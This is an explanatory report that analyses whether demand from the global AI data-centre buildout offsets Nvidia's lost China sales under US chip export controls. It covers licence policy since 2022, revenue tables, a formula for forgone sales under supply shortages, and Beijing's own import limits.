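# Whether the global AI buildout makes chip export denial commercially sustainable

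## Chip export denial, the AI buildout and what "commercially sustainable" means

Chip export denial is the practice of keeping certain advanced chips out of a country, either by refusing the licences exporters need or by attaching conditions that stop the sales. The United States has applied it to China since October 2022 for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. BIS justified them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by saying that China uses such chips to produce advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

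Chip export denial costs American chip companies sales. They have still grown very fast, because over the same years cloud companies, AI developers and governments elsewhere have spent heavily on data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. This wave of construction is called the AI buildout. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, doubled its quarterly revenue between October 2025 and October 2026, and licensed chip sales to China made up only about 2% of the later figure, based on numbers in Financial Express (2026). The buildout therefore appears to make up for the lost sales. It is harder to establish whether it really does, for which companies, and what would happen if investment slowed.

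### AI chips and who makes them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well, and running the finished model produces answers. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, with very fast memory beside them. The design grew out of graphics processors, and many people still call these chips GPUs (graphics processing units).

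Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design AI chips but do not own the factories that make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors on discs of silicon called wafers, a few companies such as SK Hynix supply the memory, and specialised plants join the parts into a finished package. Nvidia (2026) lists its reliance on other companies to manufacture, assemble, package and test its products among the risks to its results. Because factories take years to build, Nvidia signs contracts, called purchase commitments, that oblige it to buy wafers, memory and packaging in future years. When customers order more chips than its suppliers can deliver, Nvidia is supply-constrained, meaning that its sales are limited by production rather than demand.

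The relevant generations of Nvidia chips are, from oldest to newest, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Two Hopper chips recur in the history of the controls. The H200 is a full-strength chip that Nvidia sold worldwide, and the H20 is a weaker one that it designed primarily for China. Nvidia began shipping production Rubin systems in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so the H200 is now two generations behind.

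### How a US export licence works

US export law can apply to a chip that never enters the United States, so a processor made in Taiwan may need US government permission before it is shipped to Shanghai. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the law covers goods of US origin, everything that leaves the United States, foreign goods with more than a minimum share of American content (generally 25%), and some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or equipment.

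BIS's Commerce Control List covers goods that need an export licence for some destinations, and it defines its entries for AI chips by measurable performance. The main measure is total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. In 2023 BIS added performance density, which is roughly total processing performance divided by the chip's area. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it did this to prevent workarounds. The 2023 rules base licence requirements on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination, so an exporter now needs a licence to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, as it does to sell one to a customer in Shenzhen.

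The exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other government agencies. The outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of sale. The agencies expect to say yes under a presumption of approval and no under a presumption of denial, and they commit to neither under case-by-case review. Companies may apply whatever the policy, but many do not bother when they expect a refusal. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast about 100 more applications a year in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), because companies that had expected a refusal would now apply. A good part of export denial therefore never appears as a refused application.

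Licence conditions can also limit sales. Under the same rule, an exporter must certify that shipments to China will not delay any order from an American customer, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the company's shipments of that product to users in the United States. A licence also does not guarantee a sale. The US government began issuing H20 licences for approved Chinese buyers in July 2025, but Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to customers based in China that quarter (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*).

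### The controls since 2022

Five steps make up the outline of the policy:

- 7 October 2022: BIS put certain advanced computing chips, and computers that contain them, on the Commerce Control List and restricted their sale to China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS widened the range of restricted chips and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.
- 9 April 2025: The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to Nvidia (2025).
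- 8 December 2025 and 13 January 2026: President Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and BIS followed with the rule on case-by-case review, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: BIS released a rule on remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network, which requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

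The Biden administration also wrote a broader AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for buying AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. The H200 decision loosened the controls on sales to China, but ten months later the same administration tightened the controls on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

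### Who buys AI chips outside China

Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. They run data centres on several continents, use part of the capacity for their own products and, in most cases, rent out the rest. Their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, is the usual measure of the buildout. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscale customers accounted for about 56% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, according to figures in Tom's Hardware.

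Nvidia puts everyone else in a category called AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, used the group's growth to argue against the idea of an AI bubble. The group includes neoclouds (newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips), ordinary businesses that run their own AI systems, and sovereign AI, which is capacity that a government funds or sponsors for use in its own country. In May 2025, Nvidia named two Gulf projects: a partnership with the Saudi company HUMAIN, and Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi.

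AI labs, the companies that develop the leading models, create the demand behind many of these orders but don't always place them. Nvidia (2025) announced in November that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, planned to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and that its rival Anthropic would start with 1 gigawatt. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A lab may rent that capacity from a hyperscaler or a neocloud, in which case Nvidia sells the chips to that provider. The groups also overlap in national projects such as Stargate UAE, whose partners include OpenAI, the hyperscaler Oracle and the Emirati AI company G42. Adding up each group's announced plans would therefore count some chips twice.

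The US government can also restrict chip sales to some of these buyers. After the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 45 countries, by The Legal 500's count. The government can use the same system to open a market, as it did in July 2026 when it approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive AI chips without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

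### Two meanings of "commercially sustainable"

A policy that costs companies money can be called sustainable if the companies can bear the cost, or if they will not get the policy overturned. People who call export denial commercially sustainable often don't distinguish between these two meanings.

The first sense gives a financial test of whether suppliers prosper without China, but the result depends on what one compares them with. Suppose a company sells 80 chips to the rest of the world one year and 160 the next, while denial stops it from selling 20 to China each year. Compared with its own past, it is thriving. Compared with what it would have earned with China open, the result depends on how many chips it could make in the second year. If its factories could make only 160, the 20 that might have gone to China went to someone else, and denial cost it little. If they could have made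 180, the company lost 20 sales even though its total doubled. A forgone sale is one that denial prevents and no other customer replaces.

Whether export denial is commercially sustainable also depends on the time span considered. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors, Financial Express reported. Any resulting losses might not show up in quarterly accounts for years. The answer may also vary by supplier, since a memory maker or a maker of factory equipment may rely on China far more, or far less, than Nvidia does.

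In the second sense, the test is political, and denial is sustainable if the losses do not create enough pressure on the government to undo the controls. The legal barrier to undoing them is low, since Congress does not have to act. BIS made the January 2026 change in a final rule that took effect on publication, without prior notice and public comment, using powers that Congress had granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An administration can also leave a rule as it stands and approve more licences. The outcome therefore depends on how much companies want the controls gone, how well they can make their case, and how much weight officials give to their losses against national security and relations with Beijing.

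Export denial can be reversed even when the chip supplier is prospering under it. On 19 November 2025 Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue, 62% higher than a year before, and Huang said that cloud GPUs were "sold out". Less than three weeks later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to Chinese customers. Huang had lobbied for months to sell in China, but Trump had also recently met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, so the timing alone does not show how much the lobbying mattered.

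Export denial can also persist when it causes a supplier heavy losses, as the H20 briefly showed. In spring 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments, yet the licence requirement stayed in place. For Nvidia this was a setback in a very profitable year. A smaller supplier with most of its customers in China and little access to the White House could suffer far worse losses without changing the policy.

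One claim that follows from the optimistic view of the buildout is that ex-China demand, meaning orders from customers that are not Chinese companies, wherever the chips are installed, offsets the lost China sales. Strictly, this holds only if other customers take the chips or factory capacity that China would have bought, at comparable prices. It also matters who uses the chips afterwards, since a data centre in Malaysia can be a non-Chinese customer with Chinese tenants. The lost sales themselves need a careful count, because Beijing blocks some of them as well as Washington. Beijing restricts imports of the H200, and Financial Express reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia had by then stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and it has not explained why.

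The other claim is that lobbying for China sales would return sharply in a downturn. The argument is that if AI investment fell, orders outside China would shrink while the purchase commitments remained, leaving suppliers with chips or capacity and no buyer. A Chinese order would then be worth much more to them than it is during a shortage, and they would press harder for permission to fill it. This assumes that the boom had reduced the lobbying, and Huang's efforts in 2025 are some evidence against that. Harder lobbying might also fail if officials still accepted the security case or if Beijing kept refusing the chips.

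## How much China revenue Nvidia has lost

Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong fell by about a fifth in fiscal year 2026 (FY26), the year to January 2026, from $25.0 billion to $19.7 billion. That drop is the simplest estimate of what export denial cost the company, but it is incomplete. Sales to the rest of the world grew by 86% that year, so an open Chinese market might have grown too. Some of the $19.7 billion came from products that need no export licence. Beijing also blocked some sales that Washington had approved.

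### Revenue from Chinese customers since FY24

The annual figures come from Nvidia's FY26 annual report. The quarterly figures come from its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April 2026, its next filing, and its November earnings call.

| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FY24 (to January 2024) | $60.9bn | $12.3bn | 20% |
| FY25 (to January 2025) | $130.5bn | $25.0bn | 19% |
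| FY26 (to January 2026) | $215.9bn | $19.7bn | 9% |
| First quarter FY27 (to April 2026) | $81.6bn | $4.6bn | 6% |
| Second quarter FY27 (to July 2026) | $96.2bn | $7.9bn | 8% |
| Third quarter FY27 (to October 2026) | $115.8bn | at least $2.4bn | at least 2% |

The October figure covers only licensed Hopper products. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, put those sales at $2.4 billion on the November call, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Nvidia also sells other products to Chinese customers, so its total China revenue that quarter was almost certainly higher.

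Nvidia's China revenue doubled in FY25 even though BIS had tightened the controls in October 2023, because Nvidia could still sell weaker chips such as the H20 there. Sales fell sharply after the US began requiring a licence for H20 exports in April 2025. Chinese customers spent $9.7 billion in the quarter that ended that month, or 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only $10.0 billion, or 6%, over the next three quarters combined. The 9% share for the whole of FY26 combines the high first quarter with the much lower three that followed.

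In the third quarter of FY26, which ended in October 2025, Nvidia began assigning revenue to countries by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of by where it sent the invoice. Nvidia believes this gives a better picture of where its revenue comes from, and it has restated earlier years to match. The change raised reported China revenue for FY25 from $17.1 billion, or 13% of the total, to $25.0 billion. Most of the difference presumably reflects Chinese companies that received their invoices elsewhere, for example at an office in Singapore. On the new basis, China sales fell by 21% in FY26, but comparing the old FY25 figure with the new FY26 one would wrongly suggest a 15% rise.

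Neither method shows where the chips end up or who uses them. Nvidia counts only its direct customers, many of which are server makers and distributors that sell to someone else. If an American server maker sells Nvidia systems to a Chinese company in Malaysia, Nvidia records the revenue under the United States, and if a Hong Kong graphics-card maker sells cards to gamers in Germany, Nvidia records the revenue under China. Nvidia offers a correction only for Taiwan, where companies assemble many of the world's servers. It estimates that 76% of its FY26 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe, and it does not assign the other 24% to any country. Outside estimates of the hidden Chinese share can be very high. The short seller Culper Research, which profits if Nvidia's shares fall, put China at more than 20% of FY26 computing revenue,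 according to Cingari, in *Huang Is Out of the Game*.

### Why China's share fell

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 19.2% in FY25 to 9.1% in FY26, partly because Chinese customers bought less and partly because customers elsewhere bought more. If Nvidia's total revenue had stayed at its FY25 level, the $19.7 billion from China in FY26 would have been 15.1% of it. By this calculation, lower Chinese sales account for about four of the ten percentage points lost and growth elsewhere for about six.

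How much of the fall in China's share each cause explains depends on which change is counted first. If Chinese customers had kept spending $25.0 billion while other customers spent what they actually did in FY26, China's share would have been 11.3%. Growth elsewhere would then account for almost eight points of the fall and lost Chinese sales for just over two. Growth elsewhere is the larger cause in either order.

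This result does not hold for single quarters. Between the quarters ending in April 2025 and April 2026, China's share fell by about 16 points, from 21.9% to 5.6%. Lost Chinese sales explain 6 to 12 of those points, again depending on the order of the calculation. Full-year figures make the lost sales look smaller because FY26 began with one last strong quarter in China.

### What Nvidia still sells to Chinese customers

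Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to April 2026, yet it recorded $4.6 billion of revenue from Chinese customers. Subtracting Hopper shipments from China revenue gives only a rough estimate of Nvidia's other revenue from China, because the company counts shipments by destination and revenue by customers' headquarters.

| Quarter ending | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Hopper products shipped to China | Everything else |
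| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | $9.7bn | $4.6bn | $5.1bn |
| July 2025 | $4.0bn | none | $4.0bn |
| April 2026 | $4.6bn | none | $4.6bn |
| July 2026 | $7.9bn | less than $0.9bn | about $7.0bn or more |

The loss of Hopper sales accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall in Nvidia's China revenue between April 2025 and April 2026. Nvidia's other China sales barely changed over that year but had risen sharply by July 2026.

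Some of these other sales are products outside the controls. Nvidia mentions gaming and workstation GPUs, which it reports in a category called Edge Computing along with chips for cars and robots. Edge Computing cannot easily explain the July figure, because its worldwide revenue that quarter was only $7.2 billion, and Chinese customers would have had to account for about 97% of it. Other sales to Chinese customers also rose by at least $2.4 billion between the April and July quarters, while Edge Computing grew by only $0.8 billion worldwide.

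Chinese customers must therefore have bought other data-centre products. They may have bought networking equipment, which links chips inside a data centre, since Nvidia describes controls on its networking products as something the US government may still impose. Manufacturers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong may also have bought parts for servers that they then sold abroad. Nvidia does not break down its China revenue by product, so the mix is unknown. The July increase is weak evidence that the AI chip market in China was reopening. Nvidia said in the same filing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's data-centre computing market.

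### Write-downs and licensed sales

The H20 licence requirement also left Nvidia with goods it could not sell. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for them, which reduced its operating profit in the quarter to April 2025 from about $26.1 billion to $21.6 billion. But in the July quarter it sold about $650 million of H20 chips outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge, according to Nvidia (2025).

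Adding the charge to the lost sales would count the cost of the chips twice. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and would have sold for $100. If the company has already made the chip and cannot sell it, it records a $40 loss instead of a $60 profit. It is $100 worse off, which equals the lost revenue and already includes the $40 charge. If the company learns of the ban before it makes the chip or orders any parts, it loses only the $60 profit. Lost revenue therefore overstates the damage once a supplier has had time to stop production.

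Licences did little to revive H20 sales. According to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, Nvidia sold about $50 million of the chips in the quarter to October 2025, and the large orders it had hoped for never came. Management blamed geopolitics and stronger competition inside China. Game Industry Library (2025) also gives a figure of $50 million, but as Nvidia's total revenue under its H20 licences up to that point.

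The H200 sold better, but only briefly. Washington began granting licences in February 2026, but the chip had brought in no revenue by the time Nvidia filed its report on the April quarter. Hopper shipments to China then brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, in the July quarter and $2.4 billion in the October quarter. Financial Express cautions against treating all of the $2.4 billion as H200 revenue, since Nvidia did not say how much came from other Hopper products.

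A 25% import tariff also made these sales less profitable. It applies because the chips must go through the United States for testing, and Nvidia has been unable to pass any of it on to customers. In the first half of FY27, Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase obligations.

On 17 November 2026, Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 3%, without assuming any data-centre computing sales in China (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). That margin of error, $3.9 billion in either direction, is larger than the business Nvidia gave up.

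### Which government blocked the sales

Selling AI chips to China requires a willing buyer and approval from both the US and Chinese governments. If only one government refuses, its decision explains the lost revenue, but if both refuse, the revenue won't return unless both change their minds.

Washington clearly caused the losses of spring 2025. Chinese customers had bought $4.6 billion of Hopper chips in the quarter when the H20 licence requirement took effect, so demand existed and Beijing was letting the chips in, but those sales then stopped.

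Washington began issuing H20 licences in the summer of 2025, but Nvidia says the Chinese government then restricted sales, so it could not sell its H20 stock. US politics contributed to this. After US lawmakers proposed mandatory features for AI chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators also reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them degraded products, which it had done to comply with US export rules.

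Beijing was also the main obstacle to H200 sales within the limits Washington had set. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to The Standard. In August, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) that each could buy up to 100,000 chips, but that ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

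Nvidia's accounts can include only a small part of the Hong Kong stock. Its licensed Hopper sales to China in the first three quarters of FY27 came to less than $3.3 billion, which would be under $5,500 for each of the 600,000 chips, far too little for an H200. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, the stock would be worth about $15 billion, more than four times what Nvidia recorded. The $15 billion is a rough measure of what Beijing's import limits held up.

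The November halt is harder to attribute because Nvidia gave no reason for it. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* noted that the halt came amid heightened scrutiny of the company's China sales, days after Huang resigned. Nvidia announced the same day that its board had formed a panel to oversee national security policies and export compliance. The company may therefore have halted sales to avoid trouble in Washington, but it may also have had little left to ship, with so many chips stuck in Hong Kong.

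Washington is the main barrier to selling newer chips in China. Mathur reported that Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips there and that the Trump administration did not grant it. It is unknown whether Beijing would allow Blackwell sales. Beijing may have refused the H20 and H200 to reduce dependence on American technology, in which case it might refuse newer chips too. It may also have found older chips easier to turn down, since Chinese companies gave up less by going without them.

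### Huang's $50 billion estimate

According to VectorShift, Huang estimated in 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia if the company could sell competitive data-centre chips there. He was then lobbying for access and had reason to estimate high. His estimate is twice Nvidia's FY25 China revenue, which was the highest in the table above and included gaming products.

Past sales support about half of that figure. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter to April 2025, mostly in the 73 days before the licence requirement. At that pace, a full year would bring in about $23 billion. This estimate may be too high if customers rushed to order before a ban. It may also be too low, because the H20 was a weakened chip and a full-strength product would presumably have sold for more.

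The estimate looks more reasonable if Chinese demand would have grown as fast as demand elsewhere. If China had kept its FY25 share of 19.2% while the rest of the world bought what it actually did, Nvidia's China revenue in FY26 would have been about $47 billion, which is close to Huang's figure and $27 billion more than the actual revenue. The same calculation for the first half of FY27 gives $39 billion, against actual revenue of $12.4 billion. That gap is also about $27 billion, but it built up in half the time. So if Chinese demand would have kept pace, Nvidia's lost revenue is growing with the AI boom, and $50 billion a year may already be too low. The FY25 share is also a cautious baseline, because the 2022 and 2023 controls were already limiting sales that year.

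Other facts lower the estimate. The licences Washington granted could not have produced sales on this scale. Even if all ten approved companies had each bought the full 100,000 chips at $25,000 per chip, sales would have totalled $25 billion. Beijing's import limits would reduce any market further as long as they lasted. Chinese chipmakers have also gained time to win customers, and Nvidia says its exclusion has helped competitors build their base of customers and developers, so some buyers might not return even if both governments approved sales.

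Nvidia may also be receiving some of the $50 billion already, because Chinese companies rent its chips in data centres abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by between $44 billion and $62 billion, The Vanguard USA reported. Kress expected no effect on revenue. If Jefferies is right about the size of that business, Chinese companies were meeting much of the demand that Huang described by renting chips abroad before the rule, and Nvidia was recording the sales under the home countries of its direct customers, such as American or Taiwanese server makers.

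## Why a chip shortage makes a blocked sale cost little

The calculation that put Nvidia's lost China revenue at about $27 billion in FY26 added Chinese purchases to everything Nvidia sold elsewhere, which is valid only if Nvidia could have made the extra chips. If Nvidia was already selling all it could make, chips sold to China would have been taken from customers elsewhere, so blocking those sales would have left total revenue about the same.

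### Replacement and growth

Growth elsewhere replaces a blocked sale only if another customer buys the same chip, or one made with the factory capacity the blocked chip would have used.

The number of sales lost in a given period depends on how many chips the company can make (supply), how many its other customers want (ex-China demand), and how many Chinese customers would buy if Washington let them (China demand):

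forgone units = min(China demand, max(0, supply − ex-China demand))

The inner part, supply minus ex-China demand, is the capacity left over once every other customer has its chips. The "max" is there because this capacity cannot fall below zero. The company loses sales equal to the smaller of that leftover capacity and China demand, because it could not have sold China more chips than it had left or more than China wanted.

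Suppose supply is 100 and China demand is 15:

| Ex-China demand | Capacity left over | Sales with China closed | Sales with China open | Forgone units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 95 | 15 |

Suppose a company can make 100 chips and Chinese customers want 15. If other customers want 120, 20 of their orders already go unfilled, and allowing sales to China would only raise the number of unfilled orders to 35. If other customers want 90, the company loses 10 sales by not selling to China, because it couldn't have filled the other five Chinese orders. If they want 80, it loses all 15.

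Chinese demand can also limit the loss, as it did in late 2025, when Washington had licensed the H20 but large orders never came. With so few orders, the formula gives a loss close to zero regardless of Nvidia's spare capacity.

### How large Nvidia's shortage is

Nvidia relies on the replacement argument. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reported that on 17 November 2026, a day after BIS released the remote-access rule, Kress told analysts that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong". By the formula, that is right as long as demand outside China exceeds supply, so the size of the gap matters.

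Nvidia gave its clearest figures in August, when Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year" but that supply would allow growth of only about 70% in FY28 (FactSet, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). The quoted phrase is ambiguous, but analysts on the call took it to mean 100% revenue growth, and Jensen Huang did not correct them. In November Nvidia raised its 70% estimate to about 75%.

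Nvidia's revenue for the first three quarters of FY27 and its $130 billion forecast for the fourth add up to about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would take that to $742 billion in FY28, and growth of 100% to $848 billion. The difference of about $106 billion is a rough estimate of the orders Nvidia will be unable to fill, and is about twice Huang's $50 billion estimate of what China could be worth in a year.

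On these numbers, Nvidia would lose no sales overall in FY28 by staying out of China. Demand outside China would have to be 12.5% below customers' forecasts before a blocked sale cost the company anything.

The $106 billion may be too high because it combines a demand forecast from August with a revenue base from November, and Nvidia has done better since August than it forecast then. If Nvidia expected about $400 billion for FY27 in August, its customers' forecasts came to about $800 billion. Nvidia now thinks it can supply $742 billion, which would leave $58 billion of unmet demand. When an analyst asked on 1 December whether unconstrained growth was still about 100%, Kress gave no new figure, according to MarketBeat, and said only that demand remained significantly above the supply behind the 75% plan.

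Forecasts are also weaker evidence than orders. A customer who expects to receive only part of what it requests has a reason to request more, and an AI lab and the cloud company it rents from may both count the same data centre in their plans. Some of the demand depends on Nvidia's financial support. Kress expected roughly a quarter of next year's business to come from AI labs that Nvidia backs with its own balance sheet, for example by guaranteeing their lease payments. A quarter of $742 billion is about $185 billion, more than either estimate of unmet demand. Without that support, Nvidia might have chips left over.

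The November rule will be an early test of whether unmet demand can make up for blocked sales. Jefferies' forecast of a $44 billion to $62 billion cut in next year's data-centre revenue assumes, in effect, that other buyers would not take the chips meant for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Unmet demand of $106 billion could replace all of that revenue, and $58 billion could replace all but the top of the range. Kress said that cloud providers with plans to sell to customers in China were largely finding other demand, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. Nvidia has kept its 75% forecast, though Kress said at the same event that it was still assessing the effects of the rule.

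### What limits supply, and for how long

When an analyst asked Huang in August to rank the constraints, he declined and said that "our entire supply chain is challenged". On the November call, Kress named wafers, substrates and advanced packaging as critical components, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. A substrate is the small board that connects a chip to the rest of the server. Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory closely enough for data to move between them very quickly.

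Memory is the most expensive supply problem. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" in August and said that prices would rise further in the next year, largely because of the AI buildout. Memory accounts for most of the rise in Nvidia's purchase commitments, which went from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The amount due in FY28 rose from $87 billion in July, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, to $203 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware. The growth forecast rose by only five percentage points over the same three months, so much of the increase in commitments presumably secures supply that Nvidia was already counting on or reflects higher memory prices.

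Suppliers are also adding capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and further investment in the billions at its competitor SPIL. The substrate maker Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level.

A shortage of electricity outside China limits how many chips customers can use, not how many Nvidia can make. Customers need land, a power supply and a finished building before they can install the chips, and Huang said that they often have to secure these two or three years ahead. Nvidia warns in its filing for the July quarter that customers may postpone purchases for lack of data centres or capital. In the formula, power shortages therefore lower ex-China demand and leave spare capacity. A Chinese company with its own powered building could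 have used the chips made with that capacity.

A blocked Chinese sale costs Nvidia little when memory or packaging is scarce, because someone else is waiting for the same parts, but Nvidia may not find another buyer when power is scarce. So far, components seem to be the tighter limit. Kress said in December that power and space for 2027 were largely in line with Nvidia's plans, as was part of what it needs for 2028.

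Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of FY28, in January 2028. Kress also said in December that she had seen no data suggesting that AI capital spending would peak in 2027 or 2028. The supply forecast is firmer, because Nvidia can see its own contracts with suppliers but has to estimate what its customers will spend.

Applying the formula to one year at a time could leave out a cost that appears when the shortage ends, because customers who cannot get chips this year may wait for them. Suppose that other customers order 120 chips every year, and that supply is 100 in the first year and 145 in the second. If the company cannot sell to China, 20 orders wait, so it has 140 orders to fill in the second year and leaves capacity for five chips idle. If Chinese customers had bought 15 chips in the first year, 35 orders would have waited, and the company would have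 sold all 145 chips in the second. Denial therefore loses the company no sales in the first year and five in the second. The loss is smaller if customers give up waiting, and for Nvidia it would not appear before FY29.

### Chips already built for China

The formula treats chips as interchangeable, but the H20 shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Nvidia sold $650 million of H20s to a single customer outside China, which let it reverse only about 4% of its $4.5 billion H20 charge.

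Billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's H20 chips remained unsold during the AI chip shortage. In August 2025 Nvidia told analysts that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of them in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased, and more if it received more orders, according to Climateer Investing (2025). Its outlook for that quarter included no H20 sales, though Huang was describing demand for Blackwell as "extraordinary" at the time.

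Customers waiting for Blackwell had little reason to fill a data centre with the weaker H20s. The gap between new and old chips widens with each generation, particularly for buyers with limited electricity. Nvidia says its Rubin systems produce 30 times as much output per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra, the later version of Blackwell. A cloud company with a fixed power supply would give up most of its potential output by installing older chips, even cheap ones.

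Nvidia had a better chance of finding other buyers for the H200 because it sold the chip worldwide. Its shipments of the H200 and a sister chip, the H100, rose in the quarter to July 2025, when Chinese customers bought no Hopper data-centre chips. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations old. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase obligations in the first half of FY27, which suggests that it could not sell all its H200s.

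These losses happen mostly when the policy changes, because a company that knows a market is closed can use its wafer and memory orders for other designs. A sudden reopening followed by another ban could cause another loss like the one on the H20, so an unpredictable policy may cost a supplier more than a strict, stable one.

### Whether older chips use the same capacity

The replacement argument is strongest for the newest products, because any Rubin system Nvidia sold in China would use parts that American cloud companies are waiting for. It is less clear that the argument holds for the older chips that the US government has been willing to license.

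All AI chips need wafers, fast memory and packaging, but not always the same kinds. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell processors on closely related processes and Rubin on a newer one, so an order for the H200, a Hopper chip, competes for capacity more directly with Blackwell than with Rubin. Blackwell still made up most of Nvidia's system shipments in July 2026, and the company plans to sell both Blackwell and Rubin for some time. But as Rubin replaces Blackwell, some of the older capacity may have no other buyers.

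If the H200 has its own production capacity, the formula must be applied to it separately. Suppose a plant can make 15 H200s but no Rubin chips, Chinese customers want 15 H200s, and no one else wants any. Denying exports to China then loses the seller all 15 sales, however long the queue for Rubin is.

Nvidia's results for the October quarter offer a little evidence that its shipments to China did not displace sales to other customers. In August the company forecast revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, assuming no data-centre computing sales in China. It reported $115.8 billion, including $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China. Revenue excluding those products was therefore $5.4 billion above the midpoint of the forecast, though it might have been higher without the Hopper shipments.

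Exporters must give certificates about American orders, and proposals in Congress to give American buyers priority by law reflect the same concern. If the certificates are accurate, licensed H200s come from stock or capacity that American customers were not waiting for, though customers in other countries might still have wanted it.

Even if none of the licensed sales had displaced sales to other buyers, the ten approved companies could have added at most $25 billion to Nvidia's revenue at the price assumed earlier. That is about 3% of the revenue Nvidia expects in FY28.

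### The lower profit on H200 sales

A sale to China can also be worth less than the sale that replaces it. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and delivering its products, was 75% in the quarter to July 2026. Kress said that current Hopper shipments earned a lower margin than the rest of the business.

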